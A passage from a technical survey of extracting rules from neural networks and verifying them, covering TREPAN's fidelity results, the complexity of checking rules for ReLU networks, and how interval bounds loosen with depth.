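| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 11.7 (105.5) | 7.0 |
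| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 89.3% | 9.5 (26.3) | 35.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 11.5 (29.7) | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task. M-of-N tests alone don't explain this, because on every task except word stress, TREPAN also beat an algorithm that learns M-of-N trees directly from the data. However, Craven chose these tasks because networks did better on them than decision trees, so the results don't show that extracting a tree from a network is generally better than learning one from the data.

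The protein-coding trees are far smaller than C4.5's, but the promoter trees are hard to read because each test has about nine conditions. In an earlier version, Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 tests instead of 31 and drew fewer inputs per node. Those promoter trees had 23.8 conditions and a fidelity of 85.7 percent. The later version's fidelity was 3.4 percentage points higher, but its trees had more than four times as many conditions.

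For telephone faults, TREPAN queried ensembles of twenty networks, which average about 10,800 weights and biases in total. Rules for every unit in such an ensemble would be very long, but TREPAN only needs the ensemble's final answer. The networks for the other five tasks had at most one hidden layer, so these experiments provide little evidence of how well the method works on deep networks.

TREPAN did less well on a network that other researchers had trained to predict the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. Fidelity was close to 80 percent after the first test, so the tree and the network disagreed on about one day in five, and adding more tests barely improved this. The tree was still almost as accurate as the network, predicting the direction of the next day's change correctly 60.6 percent of the time, compared with 61.6 percent for the network.

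### What agreement on a sample establishes

High fidelity limits how much accuracy can differ on the same inputs. If a tree and a network agree on 96 percent of cases, their accuracies can't differ by more than 4 percentage points, but even that difference can matter. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted a linear model to a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The linear model matched the network closely, with a score of 0.9186, but predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did.

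An uninformative rule can also have high fidelity. If a network assigns class 0 to 95 percent of inputs, the rule "always class 0" has 95 percent fidelity but doesn't show when the network assigns class 1.

Suppose that a set of rules agrees with the network on all of 10,000 random queries. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

This equals 0.05 when p is about 0.0003, so we can be 95 percent confident that the rules disagree with the network on at most about 0.03 percent of inputs. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of queries. The queries must be new, because a learner can adjust its rules to fit the ones it has already seen.

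The limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the queries. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has a certain combination of symptoms. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the 10,000 queries describes such a patient, so the rules could be wrong about all such patients and still match the network on every query. With 30 Boolean inputs and every combination equally likely, 0.03 percent of the possible combinations is about 322,000. If the rules are wrong about only one combination, the chance of finding it with 10,000 queries is about one in 107,000.

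A proof covers rare inputs as well as common ones, which matters when a single failure could do serious harm or when someone can deliberately choose inputs to cause one. For a robot arm that might hit its table, a low average rate of disagreement doesn't guarantee that any particular movement is safe. Craven and Shavlik objected to relying on proof because Thrun could verify M-of-N rules but had no search that found concise sets of them.

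*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that there are options between agreement on a sample and agreement everywhere. The survey also suggests fitting trees to a network's answers with exact optimisation, which would find the best tree of a given size instead of building one greedily. That tree would be the best for the sampled inputs, but not necessarily for other inputs.

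### Fitting rules first and proving them afterwards

Thrun suggested checking a decision tree's rules with VIA, which avoids having to choose between the two approaches. He had in mind trees that learn from the training data, but TREPAN's trees are better candidates because TREPAN tries to separate the classes the network assigns. When the inputs are Boolean, the path to each leaf is a list of linear constraints, so VIA can test it directly. A test on real-valued inputs, such as "at least one of x₁ < 0.6 and x₂ > 0.3", isn't a linear constraint, and VIA would need a separate proof for each way of satisfying it.

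Most of these trees would fail the check for at least one leaf. Whenever fidelity is below 100 percent, some leaf has a known counterexample, so its rule is invalid. The learner can add that counterexample to its data and split the leaf again, but this makes the tree larger. If VIA finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the rule is only as reliable as the sample that supports it.

*Prophecy* follows a similar sequence for rules about which units are on or off. It infers the rules from recorded activations, validates them statistically, and can then try to prove them for a chosen class. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces each block of layers in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with an approximation. Each approximation has a certificate that a program can recheck, but the certificate only records how well the approximation matches the block on a given set of data.

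In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) used a solver to find an error in an extracted program that did not show up in the examples. Somani took parts of transformers that track quotation marks or count brackets, fitted a small ReLU network to each part's behaviour, and looked for a short program that does the same. Both programs agreed with all the examples used to fit or select them. The solver, which either finds an input that meets given constraints or proves that none exists, then found a counterexample for the quotation-mark program. Given a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, the program chose a double closing mark and the network a single one. The solver proved that the bracket program matches its ReLU network on every input in a limited set. This proof applies to the transformer part only if the network matches that part on the whole set.

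Somani also tested simplified parts of a transformer about the size of GPT-2 small, an early language model. One part gave the correct type of closing bracket for all 256 prompts used to select it, but for only 247 of 256 new ones. Another, selected on 512 prompts, was correct for 255 of 256 new ones. A third was correct for all 512 new prompts, but it was hardly simpler than the full model because it kept all 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text.

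For quotation marks, Somani proved a much simpler part correct, but only for 1,280 listed prompts and only after replacing an attention head with a short program and adjusting its output weights. Somani acknowledges that the proof applies to this altered network, not the original.

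## Does the difficulty lie in the problem or in the methods?

When a network has hidden units, each of the three approaches sacrifices brevity, some of the valid rules, or certainty about inputs that nobody queried. A better method might avoid these losses, unless the task is too hard for any method to be both fast and always right. Computational complexity theory, which studies how running time grows with problem size, can partly settle whether it is.

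### Classes of problems

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². For n = 100, n² is 10,000, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.

NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether changing at most three inputs can change the class a network assigns. The evidence is the changed input, which a computer can check by running the network once. coNP contains the problems for which every "no" answer has such evidence. Whether a rule is valid is a coNP problem because one counterexample proves that a rule is invalid, though a valid rule may not have a short proof.

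Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma-two-p") contains harder problems, such as deciding whether some valid rule with at most five conditions covers a given input. Someone who guesses the right conditions still has to show that the rule has no counterexample, which is a coNP problem. #P contains counting problems, such as counting the inputs that meet a condition and get class 1.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP and coNP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, meaning that P differs from NP, but nobody has proved it.

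### The same questions for different classifiers

Barceló and colleagues used these classes to compare single-layer networks, decision trees and multilayer ReLU networks, all with Boolean inputs. *Even-if Explanations* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) added the question of how many inputs can change while the predicted class stays the same.

| Question | Single-layer network | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
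|---|---|---|---|
| Is this rule valid? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Does a valid rule with at most k conditions cover this input? | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k inputs change the class? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Can at least k inputs change without changing the class? | P | P | NP-complete |
| How many inputs that meet this condition get class 1? | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

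For a single-layer network, sorting the inputs by how much changing each one lowers the net input gives both the smallest change that alters the class and the largest change that leaves it the same. To find the smallest, one starts with the inputs that lower the net input most. Craven's five-input unit gives (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) a net input of 5, and switching off x₁, which has the largest weight, lowers this to −1, so one change is enough to alter the class. To find the largest, one starts with the inputs that lower the net input least. In an example from Alfano and colleagues, a hiring classifier rejects only applicants who want a part-time job and a monthly salary of at least $5,000. It accepts someone who applies for a full-time, on-site job at a salary below $5,000, and would still accept them if they wanted to work remotely for at least $5,000, which changes two of the three inputs. Changing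 all three would lead to a rejection.

As the decision-tree column shows, one can quickly check whether a rule is valid by following the tree's branches, but finding the shortest valid rule for an input is NP-complete. Trees are better than single-layer networks for exact counting but worse for short explanations, so neither is easier to interpret in every respect.

For multilayer networks, the Σ₂ᵖ result applies only to finding the shortest rule. Craven and Shavlik's 1994 method finds a maximally general rule with at most one check per input. Each check is still a coNP problem, and the rule may not be the shortest.

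Counting is #P-complete for single-layer networks only because their weights can have many digits. With 20 inputs and whole-number weights between −10 and 10, there are 1,048,576 input combinations but at most 201 possible sums. An algorithm can go through the inputs one at a time and record how many combinations lead to each sum. But Barceló and colleagues show that counting stays #P-complete for multilayer networks even with small whole-number weights.

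The two kinds of network also differ in how hard it is to approximate the number of inputs that get class 1. For a single-layer network, an algorithm can come within any chosen percentage of the true count in polynomial time, without random sampling. For a multilayer network, this is impossible under standard assumptions. An estimate within 50 percent of the true count would be zero exactly when the count is zero, so it would show whether any input gets class 1, which is as hard as checking a rule for class 0.

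### How hidden units encode a logical formula

The complexity jumps from P to coNP-complete because hidden units can compute logical operations. For inputs of 0 and 1, a ReLU unit that computes relu(1 − x) outputs "not x", and one that computes relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs "x₁ and x₂". Combining these gives "or", so a network can represent any logical formula without being much larger than the formula.

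This connects rules to the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true. It is the standard NP-complete problem. Consider the formula

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂)

Each expression in brackets is a clause. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give each clause one hidden unit, which has the value 1 if the input violates the clause and 0 otherwise. For this formula the units are

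h₁ = relu(1 − x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = relu(x₁ − x₂)
h₃ = relu(x₂)

Suppose the network gives class 1 when 0.5 − h₁ − h₂ − h₃ is above zero. An input then gets class 1 only if it violates no clause, so class 1 means that the formula is true.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Net input of the output unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
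| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

Every input violates one clause, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the rule "every input gets class 0" is valid. If the clause "not x₂" and its hidden unit were removed, both inputs with x₂ true would have a net input of 0.5 and get class 1. The rule would then be invalid, and its counterexamples would be exactly the inputs that make the shorter formula true.

The same construction works for a formula with thousands of variables and clauses, and building the network takes little time. The rule "every input gets class 0" is valid exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A fast algorithm that could correctly check any rule about any multilayer network would therefore give a fast way to solve satisfiability, and with it every problem in NP.

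A single-layer network can't use this construction because it has no way to stop one clause from cancelling another. Without the ReLU functions, the three hidden values in the example add up to

(1 − x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = 1 − x₂

When x₂ is true, this sum is 0 and the network would give class 1, even though the input violates the third clause. The ReLU functions replace negative values with 0, so satisfying one clause by a wide margin can't make up for violating another.

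Sigmoid units can do the same job if they are steep enough. With h₁ = σ(20 × (0.5 − x₁ − x₂)), where σ is the logistic function, the unit's activation is 0.99995 when the clause is violated and at most 0.00005 when it isn't. With similar units for the other two clauses, these errors are far too small to change the class. The published theorems mostly concern ReLU and threshold units because, as Wurm points out, a theory of sigmoid networks also has to specify how precisely a computer evaluates the function.

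### Which failures are unavoidable

Gallant's forward pass fails to prove the valid rule in the three-clause example. With both inputs free, each hidden unit's activation interval is 0 to 1, so the upper bound on the output unit's net input is 0.5 and the test cannot rule out class 1.

If P differs from NP, any method that always runs in polynomial time and accepts only valid rules must miss some valid ones. A method can avoid missing valid rules by running for a very long time on some networks, or by occasionally accepting an invalid rule.

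Combining rules from separate units doesn't avoid the problem either. If the method always and quickly produced exact rules from inputs to class 1, one could decide whether the formula was satisfiable by checking whether there were any rules for class 1. Random queries are also unreliable, because they can easily miss the only input that makes a long formula true.

However, the theorem doesn't explain every failure. In an earlier network with three hidden units, Gallant's test was too weak to prove "if x₁, then class 1", which VIA proved in its first backward step. The theorem guarantees that any given fast method will miss some valid rules, but it doesn't show which rules those are or how often they occur in practice.

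### One hidden layer is enough

The three-clause network has only one hidden layer, but it relies on Boolean inputs. With real-valued inputs, a network built from a formula might give class 1 to a value such as 0.5, which stands for neither true nor false. Sälzer and Lange solve this by adding two hidden units for each input xᵢ, which together compute

relu(0.5 − xᵢ) + relu(xᵢ − 0.5)

For inputs between 0 and 1, this sum reaches 0.5 only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. The output adds these sums for all n inputs and subtracts the values of the clause units. It reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and no clause is violated. The rule "for all inputs between 0 and 1, the output is below n/2" is therefore valid exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. With m clauses, the network needs 2n + m hidden units, or seven for the example.

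Sälzer and Lange also repaired a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that finding an input with a specified kind of output is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The proof used a construction meant to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1. With a tolerance of 0.01, it computes relu(0.01 − x) + relu(x − 0.99) and accepts any result from 0 to 0.01. But x = 0.5 gives 0, so it is accepted too. Katz and colleagues fixed this part in a later version. The proof that the problem belongs to NP also lacked a step, because a real-valued counterexample might have had too many digits to check quickly. Sälzer and Lange proved that if a counterexample exists, there is one with few enough digits to check quickly.

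Their proof shows that the hard part is finding which ReLU units are on in a counterexample. Once that pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly find a counterexample with that pattern or show that there is none. However, h hidden units allow up to 2ʰ patterns. If the number of hidden units has a fixed limit, checking takes polynomial time. The network for Thrun's robot arm had five sigmoid units. If they were ReLU units instead, 32 linear programs would be enough to check exactly any box rule about the height of the arm's tip. With 300 units, there could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

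Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard when every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, for any positive rational numbers c and d. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on using specific values such as −1, 0, 0.5 and 1, as the networks built from formulas do, though this version needs more than one hidden layer. They also show that limiting each ReLU unit to one input doesn't make the problem easy if the network has other units that only add up their inputs.

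### Separating shallow networks from deep ones

Rule checking is already coNP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and remains so with more layers, so complexity classes like this one can't show that deeper networks are harder to interpret. Barceló and colleagues therefore used parameterised complexity, which separately measures how one part of the problem, treated as a small number k, affects its difficulty.

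For example, k can be the number of inputs one may change to alter the class. With 100 inputs, there are 161,700 ways to choose three of them and about 17 trillion ways to choose ten. The number of steps needed to try every choice grows roughly like nᵏ, where n is the number of inputs. An algorithm that took 2ᵏ × n steps would need only 102,400 steps for n = 100 and k = 10. Some NP-complete problems have algorithms of this faster kind, while others probably don't.

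Researchers sort the second group into levels that correspond to logical circuits of increasing depth. Barceló and colleagues used a version in which every gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. They proved that, for networks with 3t + 3 layers of weights, finding a small change that alters the class is at least as hard as level t and no harder than level 3t + 7.

For t = 1, this covers networks with six layers of weights (five hidden layers), for which the problem is no harder than level 10. For t = 11, it covers networks with 36 layers of weights (35 hidden layers), for which the problem is at least as hard as level 11. If level 11 is strictly harder than level 10, the problem is harder for the 36-layer networks than for the six-layer ones.

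This result gives limited mathematical support to the belief that shallow networks are easier to interpret. Nobody has proved that each level is harder than the one below. The number of digits in each weight must grow at most logarithmically with the number of units. The deeper network must have more than three times as many layers as the shallower one, so the theorem can't compare six layers with seven, or even with 18. The theorem also concerns small changes to an input, and doesn't show that checking a rule gets harder with depth.

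### How the form of a rule affects the difficulty

Three decades after Thrun began proving extracted rules, Wurm found that checking a rule for a ReLU network is coNP-complete, whether it is a box, oblique or M-of-N rule. Every box rule is an oblique rule, and every oblique rule is equivalent to an M-of-N rule with a single condition. Wurm therefore only had to prove that checking box rules is coNP-hard and that checking M-of-N rules is in coNP.

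To refute an M-of-N rule, it is enough to list which of its conditions hold and which hidden units are on for some counterexample. Linear programming can then check whether an input with this pattern exists. The compact M-of-N form therefore doesn't move the problem into a harder complexity class, although it may affect a particular program's running time.

Wurm also studied rules about direction, such as "raising x₁ never moves the network away from class 1". Checking such a rule only requires looking at the sign of one weight in a single-layer network, but it is coNP-complete in general for multilayer ReLU networks. Wurm turns this problem into an ordinary rule check by placing two copies of the network side by side, one for the original input and one for the changed input.

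His proof for Boolean networks, which use threshold units and weights of −1, 0 and 1, places the difficulty in the rule's condition instead. The condition can be any logical formula, and the proof pairs it with a conclusion that can never be true. The rule is then valid exactly when no input meets its condition, whatever the network computes. The proof would apply equally to a network with no hidden layer, so it does not show how hidden units affect the difficulty.

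The worst-case sum therefore works only when the conditions are simple enough. With Boolean inputs, even one linear inequality can make a rule hard to check in a single-layer network. Suppose the rule is that if the chosen items weigh at most 50 kilograms in total, their total value is at most 1,000. A counterexample is a set of items that fits the weight limit and is worth more than 1,000. Deciding whether one exists is the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete. With real-valued inputs in a box, the same check is a linear program and takes polynomial time.

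This matters for claims that rule extraction is hard in general. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) cites a 1996 workshop paper by Golea for the finding that extracting rules from a network and learning them directly from data are both NP-hard "in many cases", but doesn't specify the cases. The knapsack example shows that, for a single unit, whether extraction is hard depends on the form of the rule. If learning rules from data is hard too, doing without the network may not make good rules easier to find.

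Finding a consistent set of rules can be hard even before anyone compares it with a network. Wurm shows that when rules can use linear inequalities, deciding whether some network could obey all the rules is coNP-hard, and so is deciding whether the rules determine the output for every input.

Zhou also argues that researchers confuse the goal of using a network to find accurate, readable rules with the goal of understanding the network. Zhou would therefore ignore fidelity for the first goal and accuracy for the second. The hardness of checking rules against a network is an obstacle only to the second goal, since rules found for the first can be useful even if they don't match the network.

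### Do trained networks resemble the worst case?

All these theorems concern the worst case. A network that a bank has trained to predict loan defaults may be much easier to analyse than one that encodes a difficult formula. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their framework focuses on worst cases, and suggest looking for the properties that determine how hard a model is to interpret in practice.

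Sälzer and Lange reply that real networks easily meet the requirements for NP-hardness, and they doubt that researchers will find useful kinds of network for which the problem is easy. This goes further than their theorems, since a real network may have a hidden layer and weights of both signs without encoding a difficult formula. Checking is also easy for some kinds of network, such as the regular networks that D'Avila Garcez and colleagues studied, in which each input can push the output in only one direction. But this restriction removes much of what hidden units add.

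A related objection is that a rule should only have to hold for realistic inputs. A rule about patients, for example, doesn't need to cover a pregnant man. But excluding unrealistic inputs can make a rule harder to check, as Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) show in *Hard to Explain*. They assume that a second model determines which inputs are realistic, and prove that the difficulty of explaining the classifier then depends mainly on that second model.

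Suppose a decision tree gives class 1 when feature z is true and class 0 otherwise, and an input counts as realistic if its other features satisfy some logical formula. The rule "every realistic input gets class 0" is valid exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Checking a rule about this simple tree is therefore as hard as checking one about a multilayer network, and the difficulty comes from the description of realistic inputs rather than from the tree.

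Simple restrictions, such as allowing each object only one colour, don't have this effect. But recognising realistic images may require a large neural network, even if a small tree can classify them. Assuming that P differs from NP, Amir and colleagues also proved that neural networks and decision trees can efficiently combine classifying inputs and recognising unrealistic ones in one model, but linear classifiers can't.

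How hard a rule is to check in a trained ReLU network also depends on how many hidden units could be either on or off when the rule applies. Suppose the rule limits the inputs to a box. A unit is always on if a forward pass shows that its net input is positive throughout the box, and always off if its net input is negative throughout. Only the remaining units add to the number of on/off patterns to check. If 290 of 300 units are fixed in this way, at most 1,024 patterns remain, but if only 200 are fixed, there may be about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

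Interval analysis can determine the states of more units when the box of inputs is small, so narrow rules are usually easier to prove than broad ones. But rule extraction looks for broad rules because they keep the description short. Only measurements on trained networks can show how broad a rule can be before the number of undecided units becomes unmanageable. This limit also depends on how tightly the intervals enclose the values the units can actually take.

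## How the cost of interval analysis grows with depth

Thrun considered validity-interval analysis (VIA) promising for deep networks. Whether it can prove useful rules in a reasonable time depends on four quantities: the work in one sweep, the number of sweeps, the looseness of the bounds, and the number of boxes a search has to split the input space into. The work in one sweep grows only linearly with the number of layers. But the looseness of the bounds can grow exponentially with depth, and the number of boxes can then grow even faster.

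### The work in one sweep

Since VIA solves two linear programs for each unit, a weight layer that joins p units to s units needs

2(p + s)

linear programs, each with p variables. Thrun's robot-arm network, if it had five inputs, needed 20 programs for its first weight layer and 18 for its second. If every layer has 100 units, each weight layer needs 400 programs, so a sweep takes 1,200 for three weight layers and 12,000 for thirty.

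Widening the layers adds more computation than adding layers does. Going from 100 to 200 units per layer doubles the number of programs, and each program also has twice as many variables and constraints. Gallant's forward pass takes far less computation than solving these programs because it uses each weight only twice, once for the lower limit and once for the upper.

Both ways of computing bounds are still in use. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes the forward pass, now called interval bound propagation, and optimisation-based bound tightening, which resembles VIA in solving a separate optimisation problem for each limit. A search that splits boxes doesn't have to repeat all this work. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that bounds for a box remain valid for every smaller box inside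 it, so a program can do the slow computation once at the start.

### The number of sweeps

Thrun showed that VIA converges but gave no limit on the number of sweeps. That number can depend on a rule's margin, the distance between the threshold and the nearest output the network can produce. In the example with two identical hidden units, a margin of 0.1 took five sweeps and a margin of 0.01 would take fifty. The number of layers and units is the same in both cases, so network size alone doesn't determine the number of sweeps. Maire's exponential rate of convergence is an average, and individual rules can take much longer.

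Stopping VIA early can't lead to a false proof, but it may leave a valid rule unproved.

### Bounds that widen from layer to layer

Suppose a network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and eight weight layers, each of which rotates a pair of activations by 45 degrees:

a₁′ = (a₁ − a₂)/√2 + b
a₂′ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 + b

The hidden units are ReLUs with biases b large enough to keep every net input positive, so each unit passes its net input on unchanged. The output units have no ReLU, and their biases remove the shifts that the earlier biases added. Eight rotations of 45 degrees make a full circle, so the two outputs equal the two inputs.

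The forward pass doesn't account for this. If both incoming intervals have width w, each outgoing interval has width (w + w)/√2 = √2·w.

| Weight layers passed | True width of each activation's range | Width from the forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 |

The first layer's intervals are correct. The possible pairs of activations form a square standing on one corner, and the smallest box around it is 1.41 wide. But that box contains pairs near its own corners that no input produces. The second layer rotates the whole box, including those pairs, and the forward pass encloses the result in a larger box. Mathematicians call this the wrapping effect.

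Intervals can grow much faster in wider layers. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) analysed layers whose weights form a random orthogonal map, which preserves distances as a rotation does. With n units per layer, each layer multiplies the width of the intervals by about √(2n/π). For 100 units this factor is about 8, so ten layers widen the intervals by a factor of about a billion. The true range of each final activation is only about eight times as wide as that of an input, however many layers there are. The theorem covers random weights and linear units, so it doesn't give the growth rate for a trained ReLU network.

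*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact formula for the loss of precision in networks of linear units. The true width is found by multiplying the layers' weight matrices together and then taking absolute values. The forward pass takes the absolute values first, so effects of opposite sign can no longer cancel. In the rotation example, the product of the eight matrices leaves the inputs unchanged, but the product of their absolute values widens the input intervals sixteenfold.

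With two weight layers, the two calculations agree for every input box only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. Each input can then only raise or only lower a given output, much as in the regular networks that D'Avila Garcez and colleagues studied. This is a severe restriction, because in a network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and no zero weights, one can freely choose the signs of only 199 of the 10,000 combined effects of inputs on outputs.

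Mao and colleagues measure tightness as the true width divided by the width from the forward pass, so 1 means that the bounds are exact. For networks with random weights, two weight layers and 500 hidden units, tightness is about 0.056, so the bounds are about 18 times too wide. With eight weight layers and 500 units in each hidden layer, tightness is at most 0.00001, so the bounds are at least 100,000 times too wide.

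Training can make the bounds looser or much tighter. Mao and colleagues compared differently trained versions of a four-layer network that classifies small photographs. Adversarial training uses images altered to cause errors. Interval training penalises the network when the forward pass allows a wrong answer. The second column gives the largest change to each pixel that training allowed for, as a share of the brightness range.

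| Training | Largest change | Accuracy | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 |
| Interval | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 |
| Interval | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 |

With adversarial training for the smaller change, the bounds were about a thousand times too wide. Interval training made them nearly exact, but accuracy fell by 18 percentage points. Mao and colleagues also tested interval training on networks with 3 to 13 layers. Tightness fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose again, so deeper networks don't always have looser bounds after training. However, interval training doesn't help someone who wants to extract rules from an existing network.

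These measurements also use much smaller boxes than rule extraction needs. Mao and colleagues calculate tightness for boxes so small that no ReLU changes its state. They cite earlier work in which only about 1 percent of units could change state under the pixel changes that researchers usually study. A change of 2/255 is less than 1 percent of the brightness range in each direction, whereas a short rule, like the one for Thrun's robot arm, lets most inputs take any value.

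### Making up for loose bounds with more boxes

Splitting the inputs into smaller boxes can offset the looseness, but the number of boxes depends on both the widening and the number of inputs. In the rotation example, each input interval has to be a sixteenth of its original width to give output intervals of width 1, so two inputs need 16², or 256, boxes. If a network has ten inputs in five such pairs, and the rule's conclusion depends on all ten outputs, the analysis needs 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, boxes. Checking them all at a thousand boxes per second would take about 35 years.

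Two more layers would double the widening again. The number of boxes would grow by a factor of 4 with two inputs and 1,024 with ten, while the work per sweep would grow by only a quarter.

VIA can sometimes avoid splitting the box by using more sweeps. For example, with only two of the rotation layers and inputs between −1 and 1, the outputs also lie between −1 and 1, but the forward pass gives bounds of −2 and 2. Without splitting, VIA can rule out an output of at least 1.1 by contradiction in six sweeps, while ruling out an output of at least 1.01 takes about fifty.

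### A valid rule that VIA cannot prove

More sweeps don't always help. A network has two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and three hidden units:

h₁ = x₁
h₂ = x₂
h₃ = 1 − (x₁ + x₂)/2

The output is y = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂ − 2h₃, and the network assigns class 1 when y is above zero. Writing the hidden units in terms of the inputs shows that y is always 0.5, so the rule "every input gets class 1" is valid.

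To prove it, VIA assumes that y is at most 0, which means that

h₁ + h₂ + 2h₃ ≥ 2.5

Since h₁ and h₂ are at most 1, h₃ must be at least 0.25. The constraint doesn't narrow h₁ or h₂, because h₃ = 1 and either of them at 1 already add up to 3. VIA then passes the new limit on h₃ back to the inputs, which limits x₁ + x₂ to at most 1.5. Either input can still be anywhere between 0 and 1, as long as the other is small enough. No interval changes after that, so VIA stalls with h₃ between 0.25 and 1.

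For example, the remaining intervals allow h₁ = h₂ = h₃ = 1, which gives y = −1.5. No input produces this combination, because h₁ and h₂ are both 1 only when both inputs are 1, and h₃ is then 0. The linear programs for the second weight layer don't contain this relation, and each interval by itself is consistent with the weights in both layers.

Splitting the input square solves the problem if the boxes are small enough:

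| Boxes | Lowest output allowed by the forward pass | Does the forward pass prove the rule? | Does VIA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | no | no |
| 2 × 2 | −0.5 | no | no |
| 3 × 3 | −0.17 | no | yes |
| 4 × 4 | 0 | no | yes |
| 5 × 5 | 0.1 | yes | yes |

In the 3 × 3 split, consider the box where both inputs are at most 1/3. Here h₁ and h₂ are at most 1/3, so the assumption about y requires each of them to be at least 1/6 and h₃ to be at least 11/12. The limits on h₁ and h₂ mean that x₁ + x₂ is at least 1/3, but the limit on h₃ means that this sum is at most 1/6. This contradiction proves the rule for the box, and the same argument works for the other eight.

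In the 2 × 2 split, the boxes are 0.5 wide and VIA makes no progress on the inputs, however long it runs. It needs five sweeps for a box 0.499 wide and three for one 0.49 wide. A user who sees no progress therefore can't tell whether the rule is invalid or the box is slightly too large.

One linear program that covers both weight layers proves the rule without splitting. Its equations for the hidden units imply that h₁ + h₂ + 2h₃ = 2, which contradicts the assumption that this sum is at least 2.5, so the program has no solution. This is easy here because every unit is linear. If ReLUs can switch on or off within the box, a program that covers several layers has to approximate them or consider their states separately.

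### A method whose cost depends mainly on the number of inputs

In *A New Rule Extraction Algorithm based on Interval Arithmetic* (2003), Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez used the forward pass to find rules as well as to test them. Their method runs the network on a single input to find the input's class. It then sets a target interval of 0.5 to 1 for the output unit that stands for this class and 0 to 0.5 for each of the others. Gradient descent, which normally trains a network by adjusting its weights step by step, is used here to adjust the limits of the input intervals to bring the output intervals closer to their targets. The starting point grows into a box that usually reaches the border of the class. If the final output intervals lie inside the targets, the box is a valid rule.

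The method covers the whole input space by going through a grid of evenly spaced points and starting a new rule from each point that no earlier rule covers. For inputs between 0 and 1, a spacing of 0.2 gives six points per input, or 1,296 points for four inputs, 46,656 for six and about 60 million for ten. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth and recommend removing unimportant inputs first.

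They also state that the number of weights or hidden units has little effect on the amount of computation. Network size does have little effect on the number of grid points, and it adds only moderately to the computation in each forward pass. But a larger network could produce looser bounds, so each rule might cover a smaller region and the method would need more rules to cover the same space. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues did not report tests that varied the number of hidden units. Their equations cover one hidden layer and their datasets have at most six inputs, so the results don't show what happens in deeper networks.

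The table covers ten trained networks for each of four datasets. It gives the average number of rules and the average share of random inputs they covered, counting only inputs for which exactly one output unit was active.

| Dataset | Rules at spacing 0.2 | Coverage | Rules at spacing 0.13 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance scale | 331 | 74.2% | 746 | 83.1% |
| Liver disorders | 6,357 | 92.6% | 19,290 | 85.1% |
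| MONK's problem 1 | 8,900 | 81.1% | 47,211 | 81.3% |
| MONK's problem 2 | 7,288 | 93.2% | 12,943 | 83.2% |

For the first of the MONK's problems, the finer grid produced more than five times as many rules but almost the same coverage. For liver disorders and the second MONK's problem, coverage fell even though there were more rules, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues don't explain why. On the balance-scale data, they also started rules from 5,000 random points outside the existing rules. This raised coverage to 95.2 percent, with an average of 2,963 rules.

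A single rule covered more than 85 percent of the input space for one liver-disorders network and one network for the second MONK's problem. These two networks were easy to describe because they assigned one class to most of the input space. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method would describe a network with a complicated boundary between classes.

### What interval bounds can and cannot certify

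The examples so far concern particular networks. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that the forward pass has a limit that no choice of ReLU network can avoid. They considered three points on a line: −2 and 2 belong to class 0, and 0 belongs to class 1. A network is completely robust for these points if every input less than 1 away from a point gets that point's class. A small ReLU network can achieve this, but the forward pass cannot prove that any ReLU network is completely robust for these points.

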